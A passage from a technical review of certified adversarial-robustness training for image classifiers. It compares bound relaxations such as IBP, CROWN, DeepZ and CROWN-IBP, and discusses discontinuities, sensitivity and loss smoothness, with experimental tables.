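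In the comparison of five relaxations, IBP certified 28.9% of the SVHN images and the CROWN-IBP bound 27.5%, but the IBP network had a clean accuracy of 41.6% and the CROWN-IBP network 65.8%. The best setting for the CROWN-IBP bound put half the weight on the ordinary loss at the end of training, and the best setting for IBP put none. According to Jovanović and colleagues, the other methods could reach a similar clean accuracy with the half weight, but their certified accuracy would drop. On the dense Fashion-MNIST network, hBox is 0.8 points behind IBP in certified accuracy and 13.9 points ahead in clean accuracy, so someone who cares about both would probably choose hBox.

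Several of the larger differences do not depend on this choice in the same way, because one network is better on both measures. On the MNIST convolutional network at 0.3, IBP had the highest clean and certified accuracy. On the five-layer CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, CROWN had higher clean and certified accuracy than plain IBP. Another configuration of the losing method might still do better, so even these cases depend on how well each method was tuned.

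Poor tuning is common in this literature. *CTBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Mao, Balauca and Vechev, retrained existing methods with the same schedules and verifier and tuned their settings systematically. Almost all of them beat their published results, often by as much as the gains claimed for new algorithms, and the advantage of the newer methods shrank. Kaulen and colleagues object that the benchmark still tuned for one point on the trade-off between certified and clean accuracy, often favouring certified accuracy and markedly lowering clean accuracy.

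Their own search optimises clean and certified accuracy together. A statistical model predicts both for untried settings, and the search trains the configurations expected to extend the front most. It varies the learning rate, the regularisation, the schedule, the training radius and the loss weights together, because their effects interact. The search uses an incomplete verifier because running a complete one on every candidate would take too long. They repeat the search with three random seeds and merge the resulting fronts.

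Most methods had configurations that beat their published results on both measures, and Kaulen and colleagues found that earlier evaluations had underestimated older methods in particular. Recent progress looked smaller on the merged fronts, especially at larger radii. No method was best everywhere. SABR, which runs IBP on a smaller box around an adversarial example, was generally stronger at high clean accuracy, and MTL-IBP at high certified accuracy. The search covered IBP-based methods, including CROWN-IBP with its move to IBP, but not plain DeepZ or CROWN training, for which the comparisons above report one configuration per network and radius.

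## Bounds that jump as the weights change

Certified training changes the weights in many small steps, each computed from the gradient of the certified loss at the current weights. Tightness describes how close a bound is to the exact value at one setting of the weights. Whether small steps lead to good weights also depends on how the bound changes from one setting to the next, and in particular on whether it jumps.

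Take a fixed architecture and input box, and treat the lower bound on a logit margin as a function of the weights θ. The bound is continuous if, at every θ,

$$\lim_{\theta' \to \theta} \underline{m}_j(\theta') = \underline{m}_j(\theta).$$

The certified loss is a continuous function of these bounds, so it can jump only where one of them does. A ReLU network's output varies continuously with its input and weights, so the true minimum of the margin never jumps, and any jump in the bounds comes from the relaxation.

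### Two networks with one weight

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Defenses*, an early version of their paper on the paradox, show with a handful of neurons that CROWN and hBox can both jump. The CROWN example has one input x in [−1, 1] and one adjustable weight w:

$$y = \max(0,\, x + w) + 1.$$

The ReLU's input ranges over [w − 1, w + 1], so the ReLU is unstable for w between −1 and 1. CROWN's rule gives the lower line a slope of 0 when w ≤ 0 and a slope of 1 when w > 0. With slope 0, the ReLU's lower bound is 0 and the output's lower bound is 1. With slope 1, CROWN replaces the ReLU with x + w, whose minimum is w − 1, so the output's lower bound is w. As w rises through 0, the output's lower bound jumps from 1 down to 0.

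At w = 0 both slopes enclose the same area, so the area changes continuously while the line's slope jumps. Jovanović demonstrates this with an interactive plot that starts from the input interval [−5, 8]. When the upper end shrinks to 5, the lower line's slope switches from 1 to 0, and its lowest point jumps from −5 to 0.

IBP gives a lower bound of 1 for every w in [−1, 1], which is the exact minimum. CROWN is therefore looser than IBP for w strictly between 0 and 1, even though it is much tighter on most networks trained in the standard way.

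In the hBox example, two hidden neurons compute the same function, and the output is their difference:

$$h_1 = h_2 = \max(0,\, x + w), \qquad y = h_2 - h_1.$$

The output is always 0. While the ReLUs are unstable, hBox bounds each neuron only by the interval [0, 1 + w], so its lower bound on the difference is −(1 + w), which approaches −2 as w approaches 1. At w = 1 both ReLUs become stable and hBox replaces each neuron by x + w, so the two terms cancel and the bound jumps from −2 to 0.

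The table adds the other relaxations. The CROWN-IBP bound equals CROWN's on both networks, for the same reason as on the toy network.

| Lower bound | First network, −1 < w < 1 | Second network, −1 < w < 1 | Second network, w ≥ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True minimum | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| IBP | 1 | −1 − w | −2 |
| hBox | 1 | −1 − w | 0 |
| DeepZ | ½(1 + w²) | −½(1 − w²) | 0 |
| CROWN | 1 if w ≤ 0, otherwise w | −1 − w if w ≤ 0, otherwise w − 1 | 0 |

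CROWN does not jump on the second network, and hBox does not jump on the first. A switch between lines affects the output bound only if backsubstitution uses the line that switches and nothing else offsets the change.

The jumps grow with the radius. If x ranges over [−ε, ε] instead of [−1, 1], CROWN's bound falls by ε and hBox's rises by 2ε. In larger networks, too, a larger radius widens the neurons' input intervals, which moves the lines at a switch further apart. If jumps harm training, they should do more harm at large radii, where the tighter relaxations do worst.

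### Why IBP and DeepZ do not jump

Jovanović and colleagues prove that the output bounds of IBP and DeepZ are continuous in the weights for every network. IBP computes each layer's interval from the previous layer's interval and the weights, using only sums, products, absolute values and ReLUs. These operations are all continuous, so IBP's output bounds are too.

The proof for DeepZ needs more care, because DeepZ treats stable and unstable ReLUs differently and because backsubstitution chooses between an upper and a lower line. It works by induction over the layers, showing that each layer's interval is continuous if the intervals of all earlier layers are. Away from the switching points, the bound is an algebraic expression in the weights and the earlier intervals, so only the two kinds of switch remain to be checked.

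The first is a ReLU that changes between stable and unstable. DeepZ bounds an unstable ReLU between the lines λv and λ(v − l), where λ = u/(u − l). As l rises to 0, λ approaches 1 and both lines approach v, the exact output of an active ReLU. As u falls to 0, λ approaches 0 and both lines approach 0, the output of an inactive ReLU. The lines therefore don't jump when the ReLU changes between stable and unstable.

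The other kind of switch occurs when a neuron's coefficient in backsubstitution changes sign, which makes the algorithm swap the neuron's lower line for its upper one or the reverse. The coefficient is 0 at that point, so the neuron contributes nothing whichever line the algorithm uses.

The same test locates the jumps of the other two relaxations. hBox passes at u = 0, where the height of its rectangle shrinks to zero, but fails at l = 0. Just before a ReLU becomes active, the hBox bounds are still 0 and u, and neither is close to v. CROWN passes at both points, and its lines jump only at −l = u, where the slope rule switches.

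A tight relaxation can still give bounds that change continuously with the weights. The early version of the paper also proves continuity for the triangle LP, the tightest relaxation under the single-neuron barrier. CROWN's bounds jump because it has to choose one of two lower lines, while the triangle keeps both.

### What the gradient leaves out

A gradient describes how the loss changes in an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of the current weights, so a nearby jump does not affect it. Balauca and colleagues treat CROWN's bound on the first network as a loss to minimise. Suppose w starts at 0.5 and the step size is 0.2. The slope is 1, so w moves to 0.3 and then to 0.1, and the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The slope is still 1, so the next step goes to −0.1, where the loss is 1. The slope there is 0, so the search stops, with twice the loss it started with. Balauca and colleagues later smooth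 such jumps away by averaging over random changes to the weights.

Gradient descent can also miss an improvement. Certified training usually aims to raise a lower bound on the margin. If the first network's output is the margin and w is 0.1, CROWN's bound is 0.1. Lowering w by slightly more than 0.1 would raise the bound to 1, but the gradient points toward larger w, where the bound does not reach 1 until w = 1.

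On the second network, hBox and IBP have the same bound, −1 − w, and the same gradient for every w between −1 and 1. Raising this bound means lowering w, which pushes both ReLUs towards being inactive, and the bound reaches 0 at w = −1. The hBox bound would also be 0 at w = 1, with both neurons still active, but the gradient points away from there. hBox is more precise than IBP only on the far side of the jump at w = 1.

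Jovanović and colleagues illustrated the effect by running gradient descent on a small random network with one input, two hidden layers of ten neurons and two outputs. They drew integers between −4 and 4 for the input, weights and biases, and a radius between 0.1 and 4.1. After 20 epochs, gradient descent on CROWN's bound ended below the result for IBP. They sampled a number of networks and chose the one that showed the effect best, so the experiment shows that a jump can derail gradient descent but not how often this happens.

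### Jumps during training

The output bound can jump when a single neuron reaches its switching point, and the dense MNIST network in the main comparison has 800 hidden neurons. Each training image has its own intervals, so the switching points occur at different weights for different images. Averaging the loss over a batch makes each jump smaller, but the averaged loss includes the jumps from every image.

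Jovanović and colleagues took a dense MNIST network with standard training, moved all its first-layer weights along one gradient direction, and plotted the lower bound of an output neuron at a radius of 0.15. The hBox, CROWN and CROWN-IBP bounds jumped, while the IBP and DeepZ bounds did not. The CROWN bound jumped much more often than the CROWN-IBP bound, which uses the switching lines only in its final backsubstitution. Balauca and colleagues also found jumps in the CROWN and CROWN-IBP losses, but not in the IBP loss, on a three-layer convolutional network trained against PGD attacks.

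Neither network had certified training, so Jovanović and colleagues also looked for jumps while the dense network trained on MNIST with each relaxation. Every 50 steps, they computed the gradient of the current loss for a single image and examined the line segment

$$\theta + t\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}, \qquad -0.03 \le t \le 0.03.$$

They evaluated the loss at 500 evenly spaced points on it and recorded the changes $\Delta_i$ between neighbouring points. They counted a change as a jump if it was far larger than the changes on both sides of it:

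$$\Delta_i > 10\,\Delta_{i-1} + 10^{-5} \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta_i > 10\,\Delta_{i+1} + 10^{-5}.$$

They repeated this for 100 images and reported the share for which they found at least one jump. This share was high early in training and lower later with hBox, but stayed high with CROWN.

The measure is rather coarse. An image with one small jump counts as much as an image with fifty large ones. Two similar jumps next to each other are both missed, because neither is ten times larger than its neighbour. The length of the segment also grows with the gradient, so a relaxation with larger gradients has more chances to show a jump. The measurements are good evidence that jumps occur during training, but not of how much they change the loss.

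In a second set of plots, made after training at a radius of 0.3, networks trained with CROWN or hBox had far fewer jumps than networks trained in other ways. This finding and the earlier result for CROWN can both be true, because the number of jumps per image can fall a long way while most images still have at least one. The plots follow the bound of one output neuron for a single example, whereas the earlier measurement covered 100 images. Since the finished networks still did badly, Jovanović and colleagues suggest that the jumps had harmed training at an earlier stage. That is possible, but the plots would look the same if something other than jumps had caused the poor performance.

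hBox offers a cleaner test than CROWN. It is tighter than IBP and by the sensitivity measure it is no worse, so of the properties that Jovanović and colleagues consider, only the jumps count against it. It still trailed IBP on both MNIST networks at a radius of 0.3.

If the harm comes from steps that cross jumps, smaller steps might reduce it. The table shows certified accuracy for the same MNIST networks when Jovanović and colleagues halved or doubled the learning rate.

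| Network | Relaxation | Half | Original | Double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | IBP | 86.6% | 86.8% | 85.7% |
| Convolutional | hBox | 85.9% | 83.7% | 69.0% |
| Convolutional | CROWN | 68.1% | 70.2% | 67.5% |
| Dense | IBP | 74.3% | 74.0% | 61.1% |
| Dense | hBox | 52.4% | 57.0% | 44.3% |
| Dense | CROWN | 55.8% | 57.3% | 61.0% |

On the convolutional network, hBox behaves as expected. It loses almost 15 points when the learning rate is doubled, while IBP loses only one, and halving the rate brings hBox to within a point of IBP. The other results fit the expectation less well. On the dense network, halving the rate makes hBox worse, and doubling it hurts IBP about as much as hBox. CROWN, which has the most jumps, hardly changes on the convolutional network and improves with the doubled rate on the dense one. These are single runs, but they give little reason to think that smaller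 steps would fix CROWN's training.

### Intervals with artificial jumps

Comparing existing relaxations cannot isolate the effect of jumps, because the relaxations also differ in other ways. Jovanović and colleagues therefore loosened the intervals artificially, by up to a looseness ω, and controlled how the loosening varied. In the continuous version, the loosening does not jump. In the others, it follows a sawtooth that climbs steadily to ω, drops to zero and starts again, with a frequency F that sets how close together the teeth are. The versions with jumps are tighter than the continuous one, because the sawtooth is below its maximum most of the time.

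At a looseness of 1, certified accuracy was 80.0% for the continuous version, 81.8% for the version with few jumps and 57.0% for the version with many jumps. The 1.8-point gain with few jumps may come from the tighter intervals or from chance, since IBP's results varied by a similar amount between random seeds. The version with many jumps also had a tighter bound than the continuous version, but its certified accuracy was 23 points lower, which is too large a difference to be chance.

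The jumps may not be the only cause. Each tooth of the sawtooth has a slope of ωF. If training sends gradients through it, they grow by a factor of

$$1 + \omega F$$

compared with those of the continuous version. More jumps would then also mean larger gradients, and large gradients can disrupt training on their own. Jovanović and colleagues do not say whether gradients pass through the sawtooth, but two of their other results help to separate the explanations:

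| Looseness ω | Frequency F | Factor 1 + ωF | Continuous version | Version with jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 501 | 82.0% | 81.9% |
| 2 | 300 | 601 | 73.4% | 24.9% |

The factors are similar, but the jumps lower the result by 0.1 points in the first row and 48.5 in the second. If gradient size explained the drop, the two rows should look more alike. Passing through two such layers would square the factor, but the squares, about 251,000 and 361,000, are still of the same order. The optimiser also makes this explanation less likely. Jovanović and colleagues trained their MNIST networks with Adam, which divides each weight's step by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients, so a constant factor mostly cancels. The factor would still change the balance between the certified loss and the ordinary loss, whose gradient does not pass through the sawtooth, but a factor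 of 501 would already upset that balance, and it did almost no harm.

The harmful version has fewer jumps per unit than the harmless one, but each is four times as high, so the height of the jumps seems to matter at least as much as their number. One plausible reason is that a training step crosses many jumps at once. The loosening after the step is then practically a random number between 0 and ω, and a larger ω adds more noise to the loss.

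This is the best evidence that jumps can harm training by themselves, because the continuous versions show how much damage the looseness alone would do. But the jumps in this experiment, at hundreds of evenly spaced points per unit, are much denser than CROWN's slope rule must produce. CROWN's own jumps occur only when the centre of an interval crosses zero, and the experiment does not measure how much of CROWN's deficit comes from them.

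### A continuous relaxation that still trains badly

DeepZ has no jumps, yet at large radii it trains worse networks than IBP on all three architectures in the main comparison. Discontinuity therefore cannot account for any of DeepZ's deficit, which Jovanović and colleagues attribute to its high sensitivity to changes in the weights. DeepZ and CROWN differ only in the lower line, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how much the jumps hurt training. DeepZ did better in four of the five large-radius settings in which both could train, by 1.1 to 6.9 points, even though it is the looser of the two on networks without certified training. IBP led DeepZ by 4.4 to 18.0 points in the same five settings, and in each of them replacing CROWN with DeepZ leaves more than half of CROWN's gap to IBP. Each figure comes from a single run, and the comparison may understate the harm from the jumps because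 CROWN's greater tightness could offset part of it.

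## Sensitivity and smoothness of the loss

Jumps in the loss cannot explain DeepZ's poor results at large radii, and two groups have looked instead at how the loss behaves between jumps. Jovanović and colleagues work out in advance each relaxation's sensitivity, meaning how complicated a function of the weights it can produce. Lee and colleagues measure smoothness, meaning how much the loss and its gradient change during training. Both groups conclude that IBP gives the optimiser an easier problem. In 2026 De Palma still attributed IBP's place as the method of choice for training to its "favorable optimization properties".

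### The degree of the bounds

Jovanović and colleagues define sensitivity by shifting all the first-layer weights a distance δ along the gradient and holding everything else fixed. Every bound in the network then depends only on δ. As long as no ReLU changes between stable and unstable or switches bounding lines, each bound is a rational function of δ, meaning one polynomial divided by another. Its degree is the larger of the two polynomials' degrees. The sensitivity of a relaxation is an upper bound on this degree at the output neurons, for the worst combination of bounding lines and stable or unstable ReLUs. Functions of higher degree can have more turning points, where gradient descent may get stuck.

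A single neuron is enough to produce a degree above 1. Let the input a range over [−1, 1] and let the neuron compute max(0, wa + 1) with w > 1. Its ReLU is unstable, with the input interval [1 − w, 1 + w]. IBP bounds the output by 0 and 1 + w, which are both linear in w. DeepZ's lower line has the slope λ = (1 + w)/(2w), so its lower bound on the output is

$$\lambda(1 - w) = \frac{1 - w^2}{2w},$$

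a rational function of degree 2.

After the first affine layer, the bounds have degree 1 in every relaxation. With IBP and hBox, later affine layers only form weighted sums of these bounds, and a ReLU either keeps a bound or replaces it with zero. Neither operation raises the degree, so both relaxations have a sensitivity of 1.

With DeepZ the degree grows at every ReLU layer and at every affine layer after the first. Suppose each layer has M neurons.

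- At the first ReLU layer, l and u have degree 1, and so does λ = u/(u − l). Multiplying λ by the neuron's input gives degree 2.
- An affine layer adds M fractions. Their common denominator is the product of M denominators, so a sum of functions of degree N can have degree MN. The second affine layer therefore reaches 2M.
- At a later ReLU layer, l and u are themselves fractions of some degree N. Bringing them to a common denominator gives λ a degree of up to 2N, and multiplying by the neuron's input raises this to 3N. The affine layer that follows makes it 3MN.

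Each later pair of a ReLU layer and an affine layer thus multiplies the degree by 3M. With B such pairs, the sensitivity is

$$2M \cdot (3M)^B = 2 \cdot 3^B \cdot M^{B+1}.$$

CROWN has the same sensitivity because it uses the same upper line, and its lower slopes, 0 and 1, do not raise the degree. The CROWN-IBP bound takes l and u from IBP, so λ keeps degree 1 in every layer. A ReLU then raises the degree only from N to N + 1, and a whole pair raises it from N to (N + 1)M.

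The dense MNIST network in the main comparison has five affine layers with four ReLU layers between them, so B = 3. Its largest layer has 400 neurons. Taking M = 400 throughout gives these upper bounds:

| After | IBP and hBox | CROWN-IBP bound | DeepZ and CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| First affine layer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second affine layer | 1 | 800 | 800 |
| Third affine layer | 1 | 320,400 | 960,000 |
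| Fourth affine layer | 1 | 1.3 × 10⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁹ |
| Output | 1 | 5.1 × 10¹⁰ | 1.4 × 10¹² |

### What the degree leaves out

The number 1.4 × 10¹² overstates the true degree. The hidden layers have 400, 200, 100 and 100 neurons, and using these widths in the same derivation gives 4.3 × 10¹⁰. The derivation also overestimates the degree when it adds fractions. After the first ReLU layer, each fraction has a numerator of degree 2 and a denominator of degree 1, so a sum of M of them has degree M + 1 rather than 2M. No correction of this kind would bring DeepZ's degree close to IBP's value of 1, so the contrast between the two groups of relaxations remains.

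A more serious limitation is that a function's degree does not determine its shape. For δ between −1 and 1, the functions δ and δ + 10⁻⁹δ¹⁰⁰⁰ never differ by more than a billionth, although one has degree 1 and the other degree 1,000. Jovanović and colleagues acknowledge that the coefficients matter too, but leave them out because they depend on the weights, which makes a worst case hard to compute in closed form. The degree also does not capture the points where a function switches from one formula to another. IBP's bound is piecewise linear, and a piecewise linear function can zigzag and have many local optima.

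Restricting the analysis to first-layer weights keeps the derivation tractable but slightly favours IBP. Training changes all the layers together. If every layer's weights moved along a line, each affine layer would raise the degree of the IBP bounds by 1, and the dense network's output bounds would have degree 5. DeepZ's degree would also grow.

Jovanović and colleagues illustrate the harm with another small random network, like the one they used to show jumps. DeepZ's lower bound was tighter than IBP's at every point along the search line. Gradient descent on DeepZ's bound still stopped at a poor local maximum, while IBP's piecewise linear bound led to a higher value. They again chose the network that showed the effect best. For larger networks, the evidence is mostly visual. They plotted DeepZ's bound for dense networks trained with IBP or hBox, and it curved noticeably.

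They also tracked sensitivity while the dense network trained, and found that DeepZ's was already high very early. They measured sensitivity as the logarithm of the degree bound, after merging affine layers that have only stable ReLUs between them, so it depends on how many ReLU layers contain at least one unstable neuron. A layer with one unstable ReLU counts as much as a layer in which all are unstable, so this does not measure how strongly the loss curves.

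The degree bounds only partly match the training results. The convolutional MNIST network has only one later pair of layers and at most about 3,000 neurons per layer, so its DeepZ sensitivity is roughly 5 × 10⁷, far below the value for the dense network. But at radius 0.3, DeepZ trails IBP by 17.0 points on the convolutional network and by 9.8 on the dense one. The formula also doesn't include the radius, although DeepZ beats IBP on the dense network at radius 0.1 and trails it at 0.3. A larger radius makes more ReLUs unstable, which brings more of the fractions λ into the bound, but a worst-case degree already assumes all of them are present.

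Jovanović and colleagues suggest that the exact degree might also rank the sensitive relaxations, since the CROWN-IBP bound has a lower degree than DeepZ and trained better networks. It did train better networks in all six of their large-radius settings. But CAP, which gives the same bounds as DeepZ, certified more images than the CROWN-IBP bound at all five radii in Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments.

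IBP is the only one of the five relaxations with neither jumps nor high sensitivity, which fits its lead at large radii. This is weak evidence that these two properties explain the lead, because with only five relaxations, other properties distinguish IBP just as well. For example, it is also the only one that does not use backsubstitution.

### Measuring smoothness during training

Lee and colleagues studied the loss along the path that training takes. They trained a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, comparing IBP, CAP and the CROWN-IBP bound. After 10 epochs of warm-up, the radius increased linearly to 8/255 at epoch 130. Lee's doctoral thesis, *Robustness of deep neural networks to adversarial attack* (2021), gives the exact settings.

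Write $\mathcal{L}_t$ for the certified loss at the radius in use at step t, $\theta_t$ for the weights and η for the learning rate. The slides by Lee and colleagues define three measures, all of them higher when the loss is less smooth:

- The loss variation is the change in the loss along the downhill direction, $|\mathcal{L}_t(\theta_t - \lambda\eta\nabla\mathcal{L}_t(\theta_t)) - \mathcal{L}_t(\theta_t)|$, for λ between 0 and 5. It covers up to five times the length of an ordinary gradient step.
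- The gradient difference is the distance between successive gradients, $\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_t(\theta_t) - \nabla\mathcal{L}_t(\theta_{t+1})\|$.
- The cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the same two gradients. It is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite.

The loss variation for CAP was measured with the random projections held fixed, since new random vectors would have changed the loss on their own.

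The learning curves crossed, so the tighter bounds started ahead of IBP and finished behind it:

| Method | Training loss at the start | Verified error at the best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 1.64 | 73.19% |
| CROWN-IBP bound | 1.20 | 75.82% |
| CAP | 0.85 | 73.91% |

The loss variation stayed small throughout for IBP but was large for CAP and the CROWN-IBP bound. Successive gradients differed most early in the ramp-up for CAP and midway through it for the CROWN-IBP bound. Lee and colleagues add that momentum, which averages recent gradients, helps little when those gradients point in different directions.

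Their explanation is a kind of overfitting to small radii. Raising the radius gradually works only if weights that are robust at a small radius are a good starting point for a larger one. A tight bound quickly reaches a low loss at the small radius. If the loss is also rough, the optimiser cannot then move the weights far enough to find a solution for the large radius.

The curves alone do not establish that a rough loss causes worse training. CAP started with the lowest loss and had unstable gradients early on, but it finished only 0.7 points behind IBP, while the CROWN-IBP bound finished 2.6 points behind. The direction of cause is also unclear, because a run that goes badly for some other reason may end up in a region where the loss is rough. The gradient difference is harder to compare between methods than the cosine distance, because it depends on the size of the gradients as well as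 their direction.

Lee's thesis adds a test of whether trained networks lie in connected regions of low loss. The test joins the weights of two networks with a smooth curve, adjusts the curve to keep the average loss along it low, and then checks for a barrier, a point where the loss is higher than at both ends. Between a network trained with the CROWN-IBP bound and one trained with IBP, the CROWN-IBP loss had a barrier but the IBP loss did not. This suggests that an optimiser could move from one network to the other by following the IBP loss but not the tighter CROWN-IBP loss. However, a different curve might avoid the barrier.

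### The slope of the final bound

To explain the differences, Lee and colleagues look at the last step of backsubstitution. For each wrong class j, it produces a linear function of the input that lies above the amount by which class j leads the correct class. The largest value of this function over the box is

$$\overline{s}_j = p_j^\top x + \varepsilon\|p_j\|_1 + q_j.$$

They call the vector $p_j$ the relaxed gradient approximation because it replaces the network's gradient with respect to the input at every point in the box. Both $p_j$ and $q_j$ depend on the weights θ.

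Lee and colleagues connect smoothness to progress in training with a theorem about the loss $\mathcal{L}_\varepsilon$ at the target radius. During the ramp-up, the optimiser follows the gradient at the current, smaller radius. For a suitable step size,

$$\mathcal{L}_\varepsilon(\theta_{t+1}) \le \mathcal{L}_\varepsilon(\theta_t)\left(1 - \frac{\mu \cos^2\varphi_t}{2\,\|H_t u_t\|}\right).$$

Here $\varphi_t$ is the angle between the gradients at the current and the target radius, and μ reflects how large the gradient is compared with the remaining loss. The step has direction $u_t$, and $H_t$ contains the second derivatives of the target loss, so $\|H_t u_t\|$ measures how quickly the gradient changes along the step. The guaranteed improvement is larger when the gradient changes more slowly.

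In the proof in Lee's thesis, a "suitable" step size is between about 0.3 and 1.7 times the best value for a quadratic model of the loss. The experiments used Adam with a preset learning rate, so their steps were not guaranteed to meet this condition. Lee and colleagues also focus on $\|H_t u_t\|$ and leave μ and the angle aside, although a relaxation could affect those too.

Their second theorem bounds how far the gradient can change between two settings of the weights, θ₁ and θ₂:

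$$\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_\varepsilon(\theta_2) - \nabla\mathcal{L}_\varepsilon(\theta_1)\| \le \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_j\big(2\varepsilon\|\nabla p_j(\theta_1)\| + R\,\|\nabla p_j(\theta_2) - \nabla p_j(\theta_1)\| + C_j\|\theta_2 - \theta_1\|\big)\Big].$$

All gradients are with respect to the weights, R is an upper bound on the length of the input vector, and the expectation is over the data. The term with 2ε comes from the absolute values in $\overline{s}_j$. When an entry of $p_j$ changes sign, the slope of its absolute value flips between −1 and 1, so the gradient can change abruptly even over a tiny step. This term is proportional to the radius, which is consistent with the finding that tight relaxations do worst at large radii. The term with R covers changes in how $p_j$ responds to the weights, and the constant $C_j$ covers everything else, including changes in $q_j$.

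IBP bounds each ReLU by two horizontal lines, so after the last ReLU its bound no longer contains the input as a variable. This makes $p_j$ zero for all weights, so the parts with 2ε and R vanish and only $C_j\|\theta_2 - \theta_1\|$ remains, which is small for a single training step. Relaxations with slanted lines have a nonzero $p_j$ and keep all three parts.

### Where the assumptions fail

The second theorem assumes that both the gradient of $q_j$ and the class probabilities computed from the bounds are Lipschitz continuous in the weights, meaning that they change at most in proportion to the change in the weights. Such functions cannot jump. Jovanović and colleagues object that the hBox, CROWN and CROWN-IBP bounds do jump, so the theorem cannot explain the results for these relaxations.

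The objection holds for CROWN on the one-weight network from the previous section, max(0, x + w) + 1, because CROWN's lower bound jumps at w = 0. Probabilities computed from this bound also jump there, and the gradient of the constant q switches from 0 to 1, so both assumptions fail at that point. Of the relaxations Lee and colleagues compared, the CROWN-IBP bound has this problem, while IBP and CAP do not.

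IBP and CAP can violate the assumptions in a milder way. Take a network that outputs max(0, wx′ + 1), with x′ within ε of x and w close to 0. The ReLU is active, and both relaxations give the exact upper bound

$$wx + \varepsilon|w| + 1.$$

Its derivative with respect to w jumps from x − ε to x + ε at w = 0. CAP has p = w, so the part of the theorem with 2ε accounts for the jump. IBP has p = 0 and keeps the whole expression in q, whose gradient is then not Lipschitz continuous. The two bounds are identical here, so they are equally rough. IBP looks smoother in the theorem only because its roughness is in q, which Lee and colleagues assume to be smooth.

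The theorem therefore doesn't prove that IBP has a smoother loss than the tighter relaxations. It still describes how the gradient changes between the points where lines switch or absolute values bend, and it identifies $p_j$ as one source of that change. Lee and colleagues' measurements don't depend on the theorem's assumptions. They record the loss and gradient directly, so a jump in the bound can show up as a large loss variation. For the CROWN-IBP bound, roughness and jumps may be partly the same thing. CAP shows roughness without jumps, so its results are the best evidence that smoothness matters apart from continuity. Balauca and colleagues treat discontinuity, non-smoothness and sensitivity as three distinct problems that their smoothing method should reduce.

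### Changing the slopes

To test directly whether changing a relaxation's smoothness improves training, Lee and colleagues started from the CROWN-IBP bound. They show that, in a network with one hidden layer, $p_j$ changes less with the weights when more of the lower lines have slope 0. They then replaced CROWN's rule for choosing these slopes with partly random rules. In one set of variants, a ReLU whose interval is mostly negative always gets slope 0, as in CROWN, but one whose interval is mostly positive gets slope 1 only with a certain probability. In two other variants, even ReLUs with mostly negative intervals can get slope 1.

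The loss became smoother as the share of zero slopes rose. The thesis gives the verified errors on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Slope of the lower line | Verified error |
|---|---|
| Always 0 | 77.60% |
| 1 with probability 0.25 if the positive part is longer, otherwise 0 | 74.47% |
| 1 with probability 0.5 if the positive part is longer, otherwise 0 | 74.92% |
| CROWN's rule | 75.72% |
| 1 if the positive part is longer, otherwise 1 with probability 0.5 | 78.38% |
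| Always 1 | 78.73% |
| DeepZ's slope λ | 74.29% |

The variant with all slopes at 0 had a smooth loss but a looser bound than CROWN's rule and did almost two points worse, so smoothness alone is not enough. The variants with probabilities 0.25 and 0.5 also had looser bounds than CROWN's rule but did slightly better, which supports the idea that some tightness is worth giving up for a smoother loss. The differences of about one point could be chance. DeepZ's slope also did better than CROWN's rule, but it both makes the loss smoother and removes the jumps between 0 and 1, so that comparison cannot separate the two effects.

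Lee and colleagues try to get both properties by choosing the slopes to lower the loss. For each training image, their method draws a random starting slope between 0 and 1 for every unstable ReLU and computes the gradient of the certified loss with respect to the slopes. It then moves each slope by at least 1 against the sign of its gradient and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. Unless the gradient is exactly zero, the slope ends at 0 or 1, as in CROWN, but the choice depends on the loss at the output rather than the area at the single neuron.

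The toy network shows the effect of such a step. Its lower bound on h₁ + h₂ was −2 max(α₁, α₂), with slopes α₁ and α₂. At α₁ = 0.3 and α₂ = 0.7, the bound is −1.4. Only α₂ affects the bound at these values, so the step moves α₂ to 0 and leaves α₁ at 0.3, which raises the bound to −0.6. This one step closes more than half of the gap to the exact value of 0, and further steps would close the rest.

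Most slopes α end at 0. The lower line αv matters where a larger ReLU output would help the correct class. There, the worst input in the box tends to push v towards its lower end, which is negative, so a smaller α gives a better bound. Lee and colleagues confirmed that their method produced more zero slopes than CROWN's rule and that its loss was about as smooth as IBP's. On a fixed network, its bounds were on average tighter than those from CROWN's rule, DeepZ's slopes or random slopes, though that network had been trained with the new method, which probably helped.

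The next table compares its verified error with the lowest among IBP, CAP and the CROWN-IBP bound in the same experiments.

| Dataset and network | Radius | Best of the other three | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 2.10% (CROWN-IBP bound) | 2.36% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 6.31% (IBP) | 4.34% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 10.45% (IBP) | 9.79% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 17.96% (IBP) | 15.42% |
| CIFAR-10, shallower | 2/255 | 48.50% (CAP) | 49.42% |
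| CIFAR-10, shallower | 4/255 | 61.88% (CAP) | 61.52% |
| CIFAR-10, shallower | 6/255 | 68.79% (IBP) | 66.90% |
| CIFAR-10, shallower | 8/255 | 70.95% (IBP) | 69.70% |
| CIFAR-10, shallower | 16/255 | 78.26% (IBP) | 77.87% |
| CIFAR-10, deeper | 2/255 | 46.22% (CROWN-IBP bound) | 47.89% |
| CIFAR-10, deeper | 8/255 | 70.86% (IBP) | 68.44% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 37.09% (CAP) | 39.44% |

The new method ranks first in eight of the twelve settings. In the other four, all at the smallest radius for their network, it is at most 2.4 points behind the best method. It beats plain IBP in all twelve. If its loss is about as smooth as IBP's, the advantage over IBP probably comes from its tighter bound. A comparison with the CROWN-IBP bound is less informative because the new method is both tighter and smoother, and either property could explain the improvement. The new method's bound may still jump, since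 each slope switches between two values.

### Moving from a tight bound to IBP

The CROWN-IBP method provides another test, because it changes the bound during a run. For each wrong class, it uses a weighted average of the two upper bounds:

$$\overline{s}_j = \beta\,\overline{s}_j^{\,\text{CROWN-IBP}} + (1 - \beta)\,\overline{s}_j^{\,\text{IBP}}.$$

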